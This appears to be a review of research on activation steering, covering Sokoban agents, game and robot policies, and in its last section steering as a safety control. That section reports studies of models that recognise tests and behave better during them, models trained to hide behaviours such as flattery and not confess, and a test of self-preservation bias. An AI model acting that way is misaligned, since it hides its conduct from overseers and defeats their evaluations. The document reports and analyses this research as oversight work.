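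In each layer, the memory holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the agent's future moves from these numbers. One kind predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

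A probe has a vector for each answer, so the researchers could edit the plan at a square by adding one of these vectors to the agent's memory for that square. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates at a steering strength of 1, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

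| Layer edited | Agent's own path | Random vectors | Box route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often had a success rate of about 30%, so simply disturbing the memory may account for some of the successes. Their results also varied widely from one set to the next.

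The success rate depended on the strength of the edits and the number of squares edited. Weak edits changed too little, and very strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range. Editing up to three squares on the long route raised the success rate at low strengths but lowered it at high ones. Leaving out the "never" edits also lowered it, especially for the agent's own path.

The same method could improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent always blocked a corridor by pushing a box too early, unless they gave it extra time to compute before its first move. Editing the agent's plan let it solve some of these levels without the extra time. The results depended heavily on which layer and which part of the plan they edited. In the second layer, editing the agent's path so that it entered the corridor worked well, while editing the box's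 direction worked no better than random vectors. In the third layer, editing the box's direction worked much better than editing the agent's path. A researcher who had edited only the box's direction in the second layer could easily have concluded that the agent was resisting.

In the two-route levels, the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step. The results therefore show that a continuing edit can keep the agent on a worse plan, but they do not show what happens when the edit stops.

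### Rebuilding an edited plan

How this kind of network builds a plan suggests how it might repair one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a Sokoban agent with the same design and found channels that each stand for a direction. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. The network starts paths next to boxes and targets, then extends them forwards and backwards each time it runs through its layers. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and remove it. If two routes compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

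Suppose an agent plans to push a box across five squares from left to right, and a researcher erases the plan at the third. The plan can extend forwards from the second square and backwards from the fourth, so the gap may soon fill in without anything detecting the edit. The same process could also strengthen an edit. If the researcher makes an alternative route slightly stronger than the original, the alternative may suppress the original and then extend further.

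*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same agent, comes closest to a direct test. When the researchers forced a worse plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it, although they gave no figure for how often. This is correction, but it happened after the edit ended, so it doesn't show that the agent can overcome an edit that continues. The researchers edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, so they suggest that the old plan may have survived on other squares.

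Bush and colleagues tested replanning differently, by changing the board. In five examples, they added a wall across the planned route, and the agent found a new route each time. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the agent switched to it in only three. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, an edit that creates a complete but longer route might last after the researcher stops editing. These examples are illustrations from hand-built levels, so they don't give a reliable rate of replanning.

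Rebuilding a plan also seems to take time. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped 59 channels that carry the plan from storing information across several moves, while still letting the network recompute them from the preceding observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to a random 37 of those channels, but by only 10.5% for 37 channels that don't carry the plan. On many levels, then, the network couldn't recompute enough of the plan from a single observation.

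None of this shows whether an edited plan recovers through the agent's internal computation or through feedback from the game. To find out, a researcher could edit the plan once and then show the agent the same board several times without letting it move. If the old plan came back during these pauses, internal computation must have restored it. If it came back only after the agent moved, the new observations would probably be responsible. Researchers already use such pauses to study how plans improve, but there seems to be no published test of whether an edited plan recovers during one.

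### Edits that miss the decision

In the 2024 study, edits to box directions on difficult levels changed the agent's next move as intended 49.3% of the time, while edits to the agent's own direction did so only 7.1% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box edits seemed to work only when they wouldn't leave a box stuck, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without leaving a box stuck. By this measure, the success rates were 82.5% for box edits and 20.7% for agent edits.

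Three attempts will succeed more often than one whether or not the agent rejects harmful moves. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded at the original rate, at least one would work 87% of the time for boxes and 20% of the time for the agent. The higher figures therefore don't show that the agent blocks bad moves in particular.

Using a better direction improved control of the agent's own moves much more than control of the boxes. In the 2025 study, the researchers edited the channels that carry the plan instead of using the probes' vectors. By the same measure of three alternatives, success rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's moves and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Much of the apparent resistance to changing the agent's path therefore came from a poorly chosen direction. Some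 of the remaining failures probably had the same cause, because the agent-movement channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one.

Editing a later group of channels, which hold the next action, worked 99.7% of the time, but this figure measures control over a single move rather than the outcome of a level.

A vector can also miss the decision because of how researchers build it. In July 2026, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, showed this with an agent that can take an upper or a lower route to a goal. The usual recipe would subtract the average activation on lower-route runs from the average on upper-route runs. But this agent has no memory, so its activation depends only on what it currently observes. At the square where the routes split, it has the same activation h whichever way it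 then goes, and the difference is

h − h = 0.

Any difference between the averages comes from squares the agent reaches after choosing a route. The vector may therefore encode that the agent is on the upper route without causing it to choose that route.

Their alternative, policy gradient steering, uses the actions themselves. The vector is the average over all recorded moves of

(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o).

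Here π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a after observing o, and the gradient ∇ₕ points in the direction that raises that probability fastest. G is the score for the rest of the run, and b is a baseline that reduces noise.

In a simplified case, the agent goes up with probability 0.43 and down with probability 0.57, and d is the direction that favours up over down. The gradient is 0.57d for going up and −0.43d for going down. If the upper route scores +1, the lower route scores −1 and b is 0, the two moves contribute 0.57d and 0.43d. Their average is 0.5d, so the method finds the right direction even though the activations were identical.

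Poupart and colleagues compared it with three existing methods: the average difference, K-Steer and COAST. K-Steer follows the gradient of a classifier, and COAST filters activations using patterns from the two sets of runs. The table shows how often the agent took the requested route.

| Method | Upper route requested | Lower route requested |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Average difference | 41% | 52% |
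| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

Policy gradient steering edited two layers, while the other methods edited one. In a separate test where it edited only the layer that the others used, it still reached 81% for the upper route. The agent was therefore easy to steer, and the failures came from the vectors. This argument doesn't directly apply to the Sokoban agent, whose memory could hold different plans before the routes split.

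### Chess moves and football matches

The chess test used Maia, a network trained to imitate human moves rather than to win by reinforcement learning. Poupart and colleagues made a separate vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. Alone, each vector made the correct move in its own kind of puzzle about 1.5 times as likely on average. With all three active, the correct move became about 2.2 times as likely. Combining the vectors therefore strengthened the effect, but every test covered a single move from a fixed position, so later moves could not undo it.

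The researchers steered simulated football teams, trained with reinforcement learning, through full matches. In one team, completed passes rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, compared with 5.6 under random vectors. The effect lasted for whole matches while the steering was on, although it varied a lot from match to match. The team's results didn't clearly improve or worsen.

With another team, a vector meant to increase passing reduced completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2 per match. Poupart and colleagues found that success depended on the team, the objective and the matches they used to make the vector, but they didn't identify the cause of this reversal. The vector may have been wrong for this team, or it may have made passes more likely at first and then led to positions with fewer chances to pass. A researcher could find out which by comparing the steered and unsteered players' probabilities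 of passing in the same recorded positions. If the steered players are more likely to pass there, the loss must arise as the match unfolds; otherwise, the vector was wrong for this team.

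## Robot policies under steering and activation replacement

Robots also correct their course as they act, but their errors are distances rather than discrete moves, so it is easier to calculate the share of an edit's effect that feedback should remove.

### How feedback limits a steady push

Suppose a robot hand has to stay above a target, and x is its sideways distance from the target in centimetres. At each step, the policy closes half the distance while steering pushes the hand 1 cm to the right:

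x ← x/2 + 1.

Starting from 0, x goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2. At that point the policy moves the hand back 1 cm per step and the steering pushes it out 1 cm. Without feedback, the hand would be 20 cm off after 20 steps.

This policy can't remove the last 2 cm, because it makes no correction when x is 0. (A steady-state error across a language model's layers persists for the same reason.) A policy with memory could remove it. Suppose the policy stores a number m, which starts at 0 and grows while the hand is too far to the right:

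x ← x/2 + 1 − m

m ← m + 0.1x

Now m stops changing only when x is 0, and x stays at 0 only when m is 1. The hand therefore ends up back above the target, with m exactly cancelling the steering. For this to work, the steering would have to stay fairly constant, and the policy would have to learn to use its memory this way, perhaps by training with steady disturbances such as wind.

Feedback also depends on how often the robot observes its surroundings. Some policies plan up to 50 actions at a time. If the policy without memory planned ten steps from each observation, the steering would add 10 cm of error before the next correction, leaving the hand about 10 cm off at the end of each batch instead of 2 cm.

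### Fixed-strength steering of speed and height

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by training a vision-language model to produce robot actions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concepts such as "fast" still influence movement after this training.

An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each neuron:

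m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Here m is a neuron's activation and v is its direction. The researchers looked at which words each direction promotes, grouped neurons with related words, and set a group's activations to a constant value. In simulation, they used OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Activating "fast" neurons made the robot hand move 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones. This compares two edits, so it doesn't show how much either one changed the robot's normal movement.

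They then steered another model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons produced results similar to those without steering.

Feedback can't explain why steering failed to increase speed. In that test, Häon and colleagues calculated steered actions at each step but had the robot carry out only the unsteered ones, so it never had a steered movement to correct. The edit was too weak even in the predicted actions. The researchers suggest the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast, which would resemble the one-sided effect of the cheese vector in the maze agent. In the height test, the robot did carry out the steered actions, so feedback could have contributed there.

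### Controllers that adjust the steering

A fixed push can also be too strong for one part of a task. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave, and steering it upwards made it hit the top of the microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore adjusted the strength while the robot moved. Their method, CTRL-STEER, measures the error e(t), which is the target height or speed minus the actual one, and sets the value of ten chosen neurons to

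α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I (e(0) + … + e(t)) + K_D (e(t) − e(t−1)).

This is a PID controller like the one Nguyen and colleagues applied across a language model's layers, except that each step is a moment in the robot's movement. The proportional term responds to the current gap from the target, the integral term keeps strengthening the steering while the robot remains below the target, and the derivative term weakens it when the gap is closing quickly.

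The integral term works like m in the example above, but it is part of the researchers' controller and pushes towards their target. OpenVLA computes each action from the current observation alone, so it can't add up past errors to cancel the steering.

Babu and colleagues trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, separately for each task. Its reward combined the steering goal with task success. They tested both controllers on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. The table shows each controller's results averaged over the four groups.

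| | Task success, height steering | Average height | Task success, speed steering | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed strength of 10 | 71.3% | 79.0 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 27.4% | 75.6 cm | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 79.1 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 78.7 cm | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

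Strong fixed steering was meant to make the robot faster and higher, but it made it slower and lower on average. The controllers avoided this damage but barely changed the robot's average height or speed. The target speed was 30 cm/s, and the PID controller raised the average by less than 0.1 cm/s.

The published settings don't explain why the PID controller steered so gently. At 14 cm/s, the error is 16, and with a gain of 4 the proportional term alone would be 64. The researchers capped α at 20, so the controller should have stayed at the cap and done as badly as fixed steering at 20. They may have measured the error on a different scale or applied the controller for only part of each task.

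Another of their measures can also overstate how well steering worked. It adds up how far the hand is above a threshold over the whole attempt, so a robot that fails and keeps moving until time runs out can score higher without raising its hand further. In X-VLA, another robot policy, strong fixed steering nearly quadrupled this score while the hand's average height fell from 104.1 to 102.0 cm.

The evidence is better on a second set of simulated tasks, where OpenVLA's average speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s with the PID controller and to 21.4 cm/s with the learned one. Task success also rose, from 40% to 45.8% and 48.9% respectively. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s but cut success to 14.9%. The learned controller's gain in success is expected, since its reward included success.

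None of this shows that the policy resists steering. The researchers added the controllers, and any persistent error could come from neurons that have little influence on speed. Babu and colleagues included the integral term because they expected steering to conflict with what the policy had learned, but they didn't test whether such a conflict caused the error.

### Drone teams, world models and navigation

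Feedback works better when the edit gives the controller enough influence over the behaviour. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a policy that flies a team of eight simulated drones. They split its activations into sparse autoencoder features and trained a small second policy to edit a few of them at every step:

f′ = mf + c.

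The second policy chooses the multiplier m and the offset c for each feature, based on the drone's current state and the task. When the drones had to follow a set velocity, the policy reduced the average error from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s, and they still reached their goals safely about as often. A fixed push along one feature reduced the error only to 0.305 m/s.

Feedback was only part of the reason. A version that also adjusted at every step but could only multiply the features had an error of 0.318, barely better than no steering. A version that could only add offsets had an error of 0.129, but the share of flights without a collision fell from 99.0% to 80.6%. With both kinds of edit, 98.7% of flights had no collision. Das and colleagues also ran the system on four real drones, which stayed closer together around an obstacle than they did without the edits.

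World action models predict future camera images as well as actions. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) used steering to help three such models work despite a moved camera, an unusual starting position or noisy images. For each disturbance, the researchers found a direction that separates normal activations from disturbed ones. They compared fixed steering along that direction with a feedback method, which adds a correction proportional to the gap between the activation and a target. If the target is 6, an activation at 5 gets half the correction of an activation at 4. The table shows average task success.

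| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed steering | Feedback steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, moved camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, starting position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy images | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, starting position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noisy images | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, moved camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
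| LingBot-VA, starting position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, noisy images | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Most of these averages have an uncertainty of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Feedback's clearest benefit was avoiding harm in LingBot-VA, where fixed steering often pushed too hard. Neither method helped that model much, which Hong and colleagues had predicted because its normal and disturbed activations were hard to separate. Their controller responds to activations rather than to the robot's position, so it can limit oversteering but can't directly correct a movement that misses its target.

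Fixed vectors can also be useful on real robots. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered policies that navigate by following written directions. They report that adding a vector for a desired behaviour helped navigation recover in unfamiliar real-world settings without further training.

### Replacing one task's activations with another's

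All these methods leave the policy's own computation running, so its actions still depend on what the cameras show. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) made a more drastic edit by recording a policy's activations during one task, then inserting them step by step while the policy attempted another task in a different scene.

To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of its action at each step with the actions from normal runs of both tasks:

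Δ = cos(action, recorded task) − cos(action, current task).

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, then Δ is 0.5 and the recorded task wins. Grant and colleagues treated values of Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties. Their main override rate is the percentage of non-tied comparisons that the recorded task won.

| Model | Recorded task won, ties left out | Recorded task won, ties included | Current task completed |
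|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The treatment of ties matters most for X-VLA, because 60% of its steps were ties. The result also depends on how movement is measured. When the researchers compared the velocity of GR00T's hand instead of its actions, with ties included, the recorded task won only 6.7% of the time.

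A policy that moves aimlessly will score near 50%, because its movement is about equally likely to resemble either task. When the researchers inserted random vectors of the same size into π0.5, its movement resembled the recorded task more than the current one about 50% of the time in one test and 45.5% in a larger one. A rate near 50% therefore doesn't show that a policy half resisted the edit. GR00T and SmolVLA completed none of their current tasks, so they weren't overcoming the edit, although they didn't reliably follow the recorded task either.

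SmolVLA's override rate of 52.1% also averages the results of two edits. Like π0.5, SmolVLA has a vision-language part that processes the images and instruction, and an "action expert" that generates the movements. Replacing activations in the action expert gave an override rate of 78.6% and sent the arm to the wrong places. Replacing them in the vision-language part gave a rate of 25.6%, and the arm tended to stall until time ran out.

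A high override rate doesn't mean that the robot completed the recorded task. In a smaller test on π0.5, playing the recorded activations in random order still gave an override rate of 87%, compared with 100% in the original order. But the paths of the robot's hand support the main result for this model. In 87% of 338 episodes, the whole path was closer to the recorded task than to the current one, although the share fell to 46% on long tasks.

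### Why π0.5 couldn't correct the edit

The result for π0.5 is less surprising given the location of the edit. The model's action expert has 18 layers, and Grant and colleagues replaced the whole output of the last two at every action position. The earlier layers still processed the current images, but the edit overwrote their results just before the model turned them into actions. No later layer could correct the change, and new camera images couldn't affect the robot's movements.

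The edit also cut a feedback loop inside each decision. π0.5 generates actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and changes it in ten small steps until it becomes a set of actions. The network normally checks the partly finished actions at each step, so it can correct for the noise it started with. Let V be the total change it made in the recorded run:

recorded action = recorded noise + V.

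With the recorded activations in place, the network makes the same change whatever noise it starts from. The new action is therefore

new noise + V = recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise).

In two test draws, this difference had lengths of 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a length of 1.03. The simulated experiments contained this error, but the researchers removed it in later tests on a real arm by reusing the recorded noise.

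Partial replacement leaves some of the feedback intact. In another simulated test, the researchers mixed recorded and live activations in the same two layers and ran 35 episodes at each setting.

| Share taken from the recording | Followed the recorded task | Completed the current task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

When the recorded activation made up 25% of the mix, the robot still completed more than half of its tasks, probably because most of the activation still depended on the current scene. At 50%, the robot almost always followed the recorded task. Its actions resembled the recorded ones more closely at 50% (average similarity 0.71) than at 100% (0.55). The noise error may explain this, since the live half of the activation could still correct some of that error.

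### A real arm that closes on empty air

Grant and colleagues repeated the replacement on a real arm with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they told the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl but inserted activations from stacking blocks, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the instruction and the activations, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, the arm first reached for the toy and went elsewhere only after failing to grasp it. Without the replacement, the robot never performed the wrong task, and random vectors of the same size caused it to do so once in 48 trials.

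The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recorded task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. It picked up another block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on empty air. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

They conclude that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed positions in its workspace. The replacement alone is weak evidence for this, because repeating the last layers' output should repeat the movement no matter how the policy normally represents objects. Without the replacement, the same policy reached for the moved object. The better evidence is that robot policies often fail in ordinary use when someone moves an object. On one benchmark, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%.

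### Removing a single layer

Architectures seem to differ clearly in how well they tolerate losing a layer. X-VLA's success rates on the four groups of LIBERO tasks ranged from 88% to 99%, but setting any one of its 24 layers to zero reduced them all to zero. SmolVLA usually kept working after losing a layer of its action expert.

| SmolVLA's task success | Intact | One layer removed, average |
|---|---|---|
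| Different goals in one scene | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Different objects | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Different positions | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Long tasks | 41.2% | 19.2% |

But the researchers edited the two models differently. In X-VLA, they zeroed the whole residual stream at the layer's output, which also erased what earlier layers had written. In SmolVLA, they could intercept only the MLP block, so they removed its contribution and left the rest of the stream in place. The SmolVLA edit should disrupt a model much less.

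The edit may not explain the whole difference, since Grant and colleagues report that π0.5 also tolerates losing the full output of some later layers. Still, a fair comparison would remove only the MLP block's contribution in every model.

The replacement results have the same problem. SmolVLA resisted the replacement most on MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, where it mostly kept to its current task and followed the recorded one only 12.4% of the time. Grant and colleagues attribute this to its design, in which every other layer of the action expert reads from the vision-language part again. But every layer of π0.5's action expert does this too, and π0.5 followed the recorded task almost every time. The simpler explanation is that replacing only the MLP block's output left information about the current scene in SmolVLA's residual stream.

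### Which policies absorb, obey or break

On this evidence, SmolVLA tolerates partial edits on some tasks, π0.5's actions follow a replacement made near its output, and X-VLA fails when it loses a whole layer. GR00T also failed every task it attempted without one of its 16 action-generating layers, and OpenVLA-OFT failed without any of the five layers tested. These results apply to particular edits, and the same policy can respond very differently when researchers edit another part.

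Grant and colleagues replaced the robot's instruction with meaningless filler words, then edited the activations to supply the missing goal. They used a single direction in π0.5 and a separate vector for each word position in the other models. The table shows how often each robot completed the chosen task.

| Model | Filler only | Filler and goal edit | Filler and random edit | Real instruction |
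|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | 4% | 93% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 10% | 91% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52% | 0% | 92% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 20% | 100% |

GR00T completed none of its current tasks when the researchers replaced its action-generating activations, but it followed the goal edit as reliably as a real instruction. The goal edit changes the robot's goal, and the rest of the policy still computes the movements from current images. Feedback helps the edit succeed because the robot can correct its errors on the way to the new goal.

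The edit also has to match how the model represents its instruction. In SmolVLA, a single direction failed in all 150 attempts at various strengths, while separate vectors for each position worked about half the time. The layer matters too. In π0.5, the goal edit worked at layers 2 and 5, after an early trial had failed at layers 9 and 13.

However, the filler words gave the robot no other goal, and the researchers computed the edits from successful runs in the same scene. The results don't show whether a goal edit could override a real instruction to do something else.

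## Steering as a safety control

Developers can use steering during safety testing to suppress a model's awareness of the test, or to push it towards honesty so that it reveals something it would otherwise hide. If the steering fails, they get a false picture of the model. They could also leave steering on after release as a safeguard, in which case a failure lets the unwanted behaviour through.

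Steering may fail because the vector is poor, has a side effect or is applied at the wrong strength for the setting, rather than because the policy compensates for it. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes how quickly this became a practical problem. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote that one test looked unrealistic. By February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had low deception rates partly because it recognised the tests.

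Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss its awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

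Developers can use steering to test whether a model has unstated awareness that it is being evaluated. They compute a steering vector by contrasting prompts that describe an evaluator with prompts that describe a real user, then steer against it during the test. If the model misbehaves more, its awareness may have been hiding the problem. Anthropic tried this kind of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in the model's system card (2025) that misaligned behaviour increased in some tests. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 (2026) also includes a direction built from contrasting prompts. However, misbehaviour might also increase because the vector directly weakens safety training.

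### When suppression changes nothing

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used suppression to check a test of self-preservation. They showed a model the scores of a current AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement. They counted a case as self-preservation if the model argued for keeping the current system in the first role and for switching in the second.

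If models had been hiding this bias because they recognised the test, suppressing their awareness of being tested should have made them show it more often. The table shows the share of scenarios in which models displayed self-preservation.

| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

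The Qwen results are hard to interpret because the rate fell in both steering directions and its standard deviation without steering was 14.9 percentage points. In Nemotron, suppression did almost nothing, but steering the other way had a large effect, so the vector could influence the behaviour.

The simplest explanation for Nemotron's result is that the model had little awareness of being tested to suppress. Phrases about being tested appeared in only 0.8% of its outputs without steering, and in 5.2% when the researchers increased awareness. A search for phrases can't detect awareness that the model doesn't express, so the vector may also have left some unexpressed awareness in place. Neither possibility requires the model to have compensated for the steering.

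### A test model with a visible marker

Donnelly and colleagues built a model to show evaluation awareness that it doesn't mention in its reasoning. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning, while still writing the symbol in its answers.

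The researchers tried to suppress the symbol by telling the model in one system prompt that the interaction wasn't an evaluation and in another that it was deployment. Separately, they steered the model towards deployment at six layers. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Test set | No suppression | "Not an evaluation" prompt | "Deployment" prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
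| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 97.9% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 0.9% | 61.0% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

The "not an evaluation" prompt clearly beat the vector on the first three sets, but the vector beat the "deployment" prompt on every set. The researchers point out that a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time. The "not an evaluation" prompt denies the exact condition that the training documents linked to the symbol, so it may stop the model from writing the symbol without changing whether the model treats the question as a test.

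The vector appears to fail on MMLU mostly because it was applied too weakly. The odds of the model writing the symbol fell by a factor of 34 on MMLU, from about 332 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and by a factor of about 19 on WildChat. By this measure, the vector's effect was at least as strong on MMLU, but the model started out much more likely to write the symbol there. If the odds kept falling at the same rate, bringing the MMLU rate below 1% would take about three times the strength, which might damage the model's answers. This estimate is rough because small errors in a rate near 100% change the odds a lot. On BBH, the odds fell by a factor of only about 3. The vector may miss some of the cues that matter there, but the researchers didn't measure whether later layers offset its effect.

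Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict the symbol from activations before the model wrote it. The direction that steered best was a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49 on three of four test sets. Its AUC of 0.93 on BBH is weak evidence that it works, because the opening word of a BBH prompt almost determines whether the symbol appears. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66. A developer couldn't use methods this weak to confirm that steering had removed awareness from a particular conversation.

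Combining prompts with steering may work better than either alone. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations. Steering changed the verdict to deployment in 27% of cases on average, and rewriting the prompt to remove test-like wording did so in 48%. Using both changed about 71%. That is less than the sum of the separate rates, so the two methods may simply work on different prompts. The researchers only asked the models to classify prompts, so the results don't show whether the models would behave differently.

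### Honesty steering in audits

Testers also use steering to make a model reveal behaviour it has learned to hide. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

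One of the investigator's optional tools showed it each answer with and without honesty steering. This tool lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%, from 35.5% when it could only chat with the model.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) replaced that tool with their own. They built a vector from 50 scenarios in which a model had made a mistake and either admitted it or avoided the question. They also fitted a boundary between honest and dishonest activations and steered only the tokens on the dishonest side.

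They used two versions of this method. Let ρ be the activation's position along the honesty direction and m the boundary. If ρ is below m, the target method moves it to a fixed position s, while the mirror method changes it to

ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ).

Suppose m is 4, s is 7 and α is 1. An activation at 1 moves to 7 with either method. One at 3.9 also moves to 7 with the target method, but only to 4.1 with the mirror method. Neither method changes an activation at 5.

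Herbster and colleagues tested the tool on AuditBench models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. The last row of the table comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on the same kind of model.

| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42–44% |
| Original honesty steering | 35–39% |
| New honesty steering | 83–91% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 83–87% |

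The improvement suggests that the original tool failed because of how its designers built or applied the vector. If these models could counteract honesty steering in general, the new version should have failed too. Herbster and colleagues credit the training examples and the choice of layer, since they steered at about layer 26 of 80 and the original tool steered at layer 40. But they changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

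These results are limited evidence for the value of steering, because text completion (last row) did about as well and doesn't require access to the model's activations. Document-trained models were also easier to audit than models trained on example conversations, on which the best tools helped much less. It is not yet known whether the new honesty vector works on those harder models.

Even so, the vector worked well outside its training scenarios. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure about facts they know, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. In a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, the target method raised the honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4%, which is higher than the original model's unsteered score. However, that version's rate of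 misaligned answers fell by less than half, from 40.7% to 24.2%.

### Will steering fail on larger models?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that developers should prepare for steering to fail. The model recovers if steering is too weak and becomes incoherent if it is too strong. The post predicts that the usable range between these limits will shrink as models improve, until no strength works.

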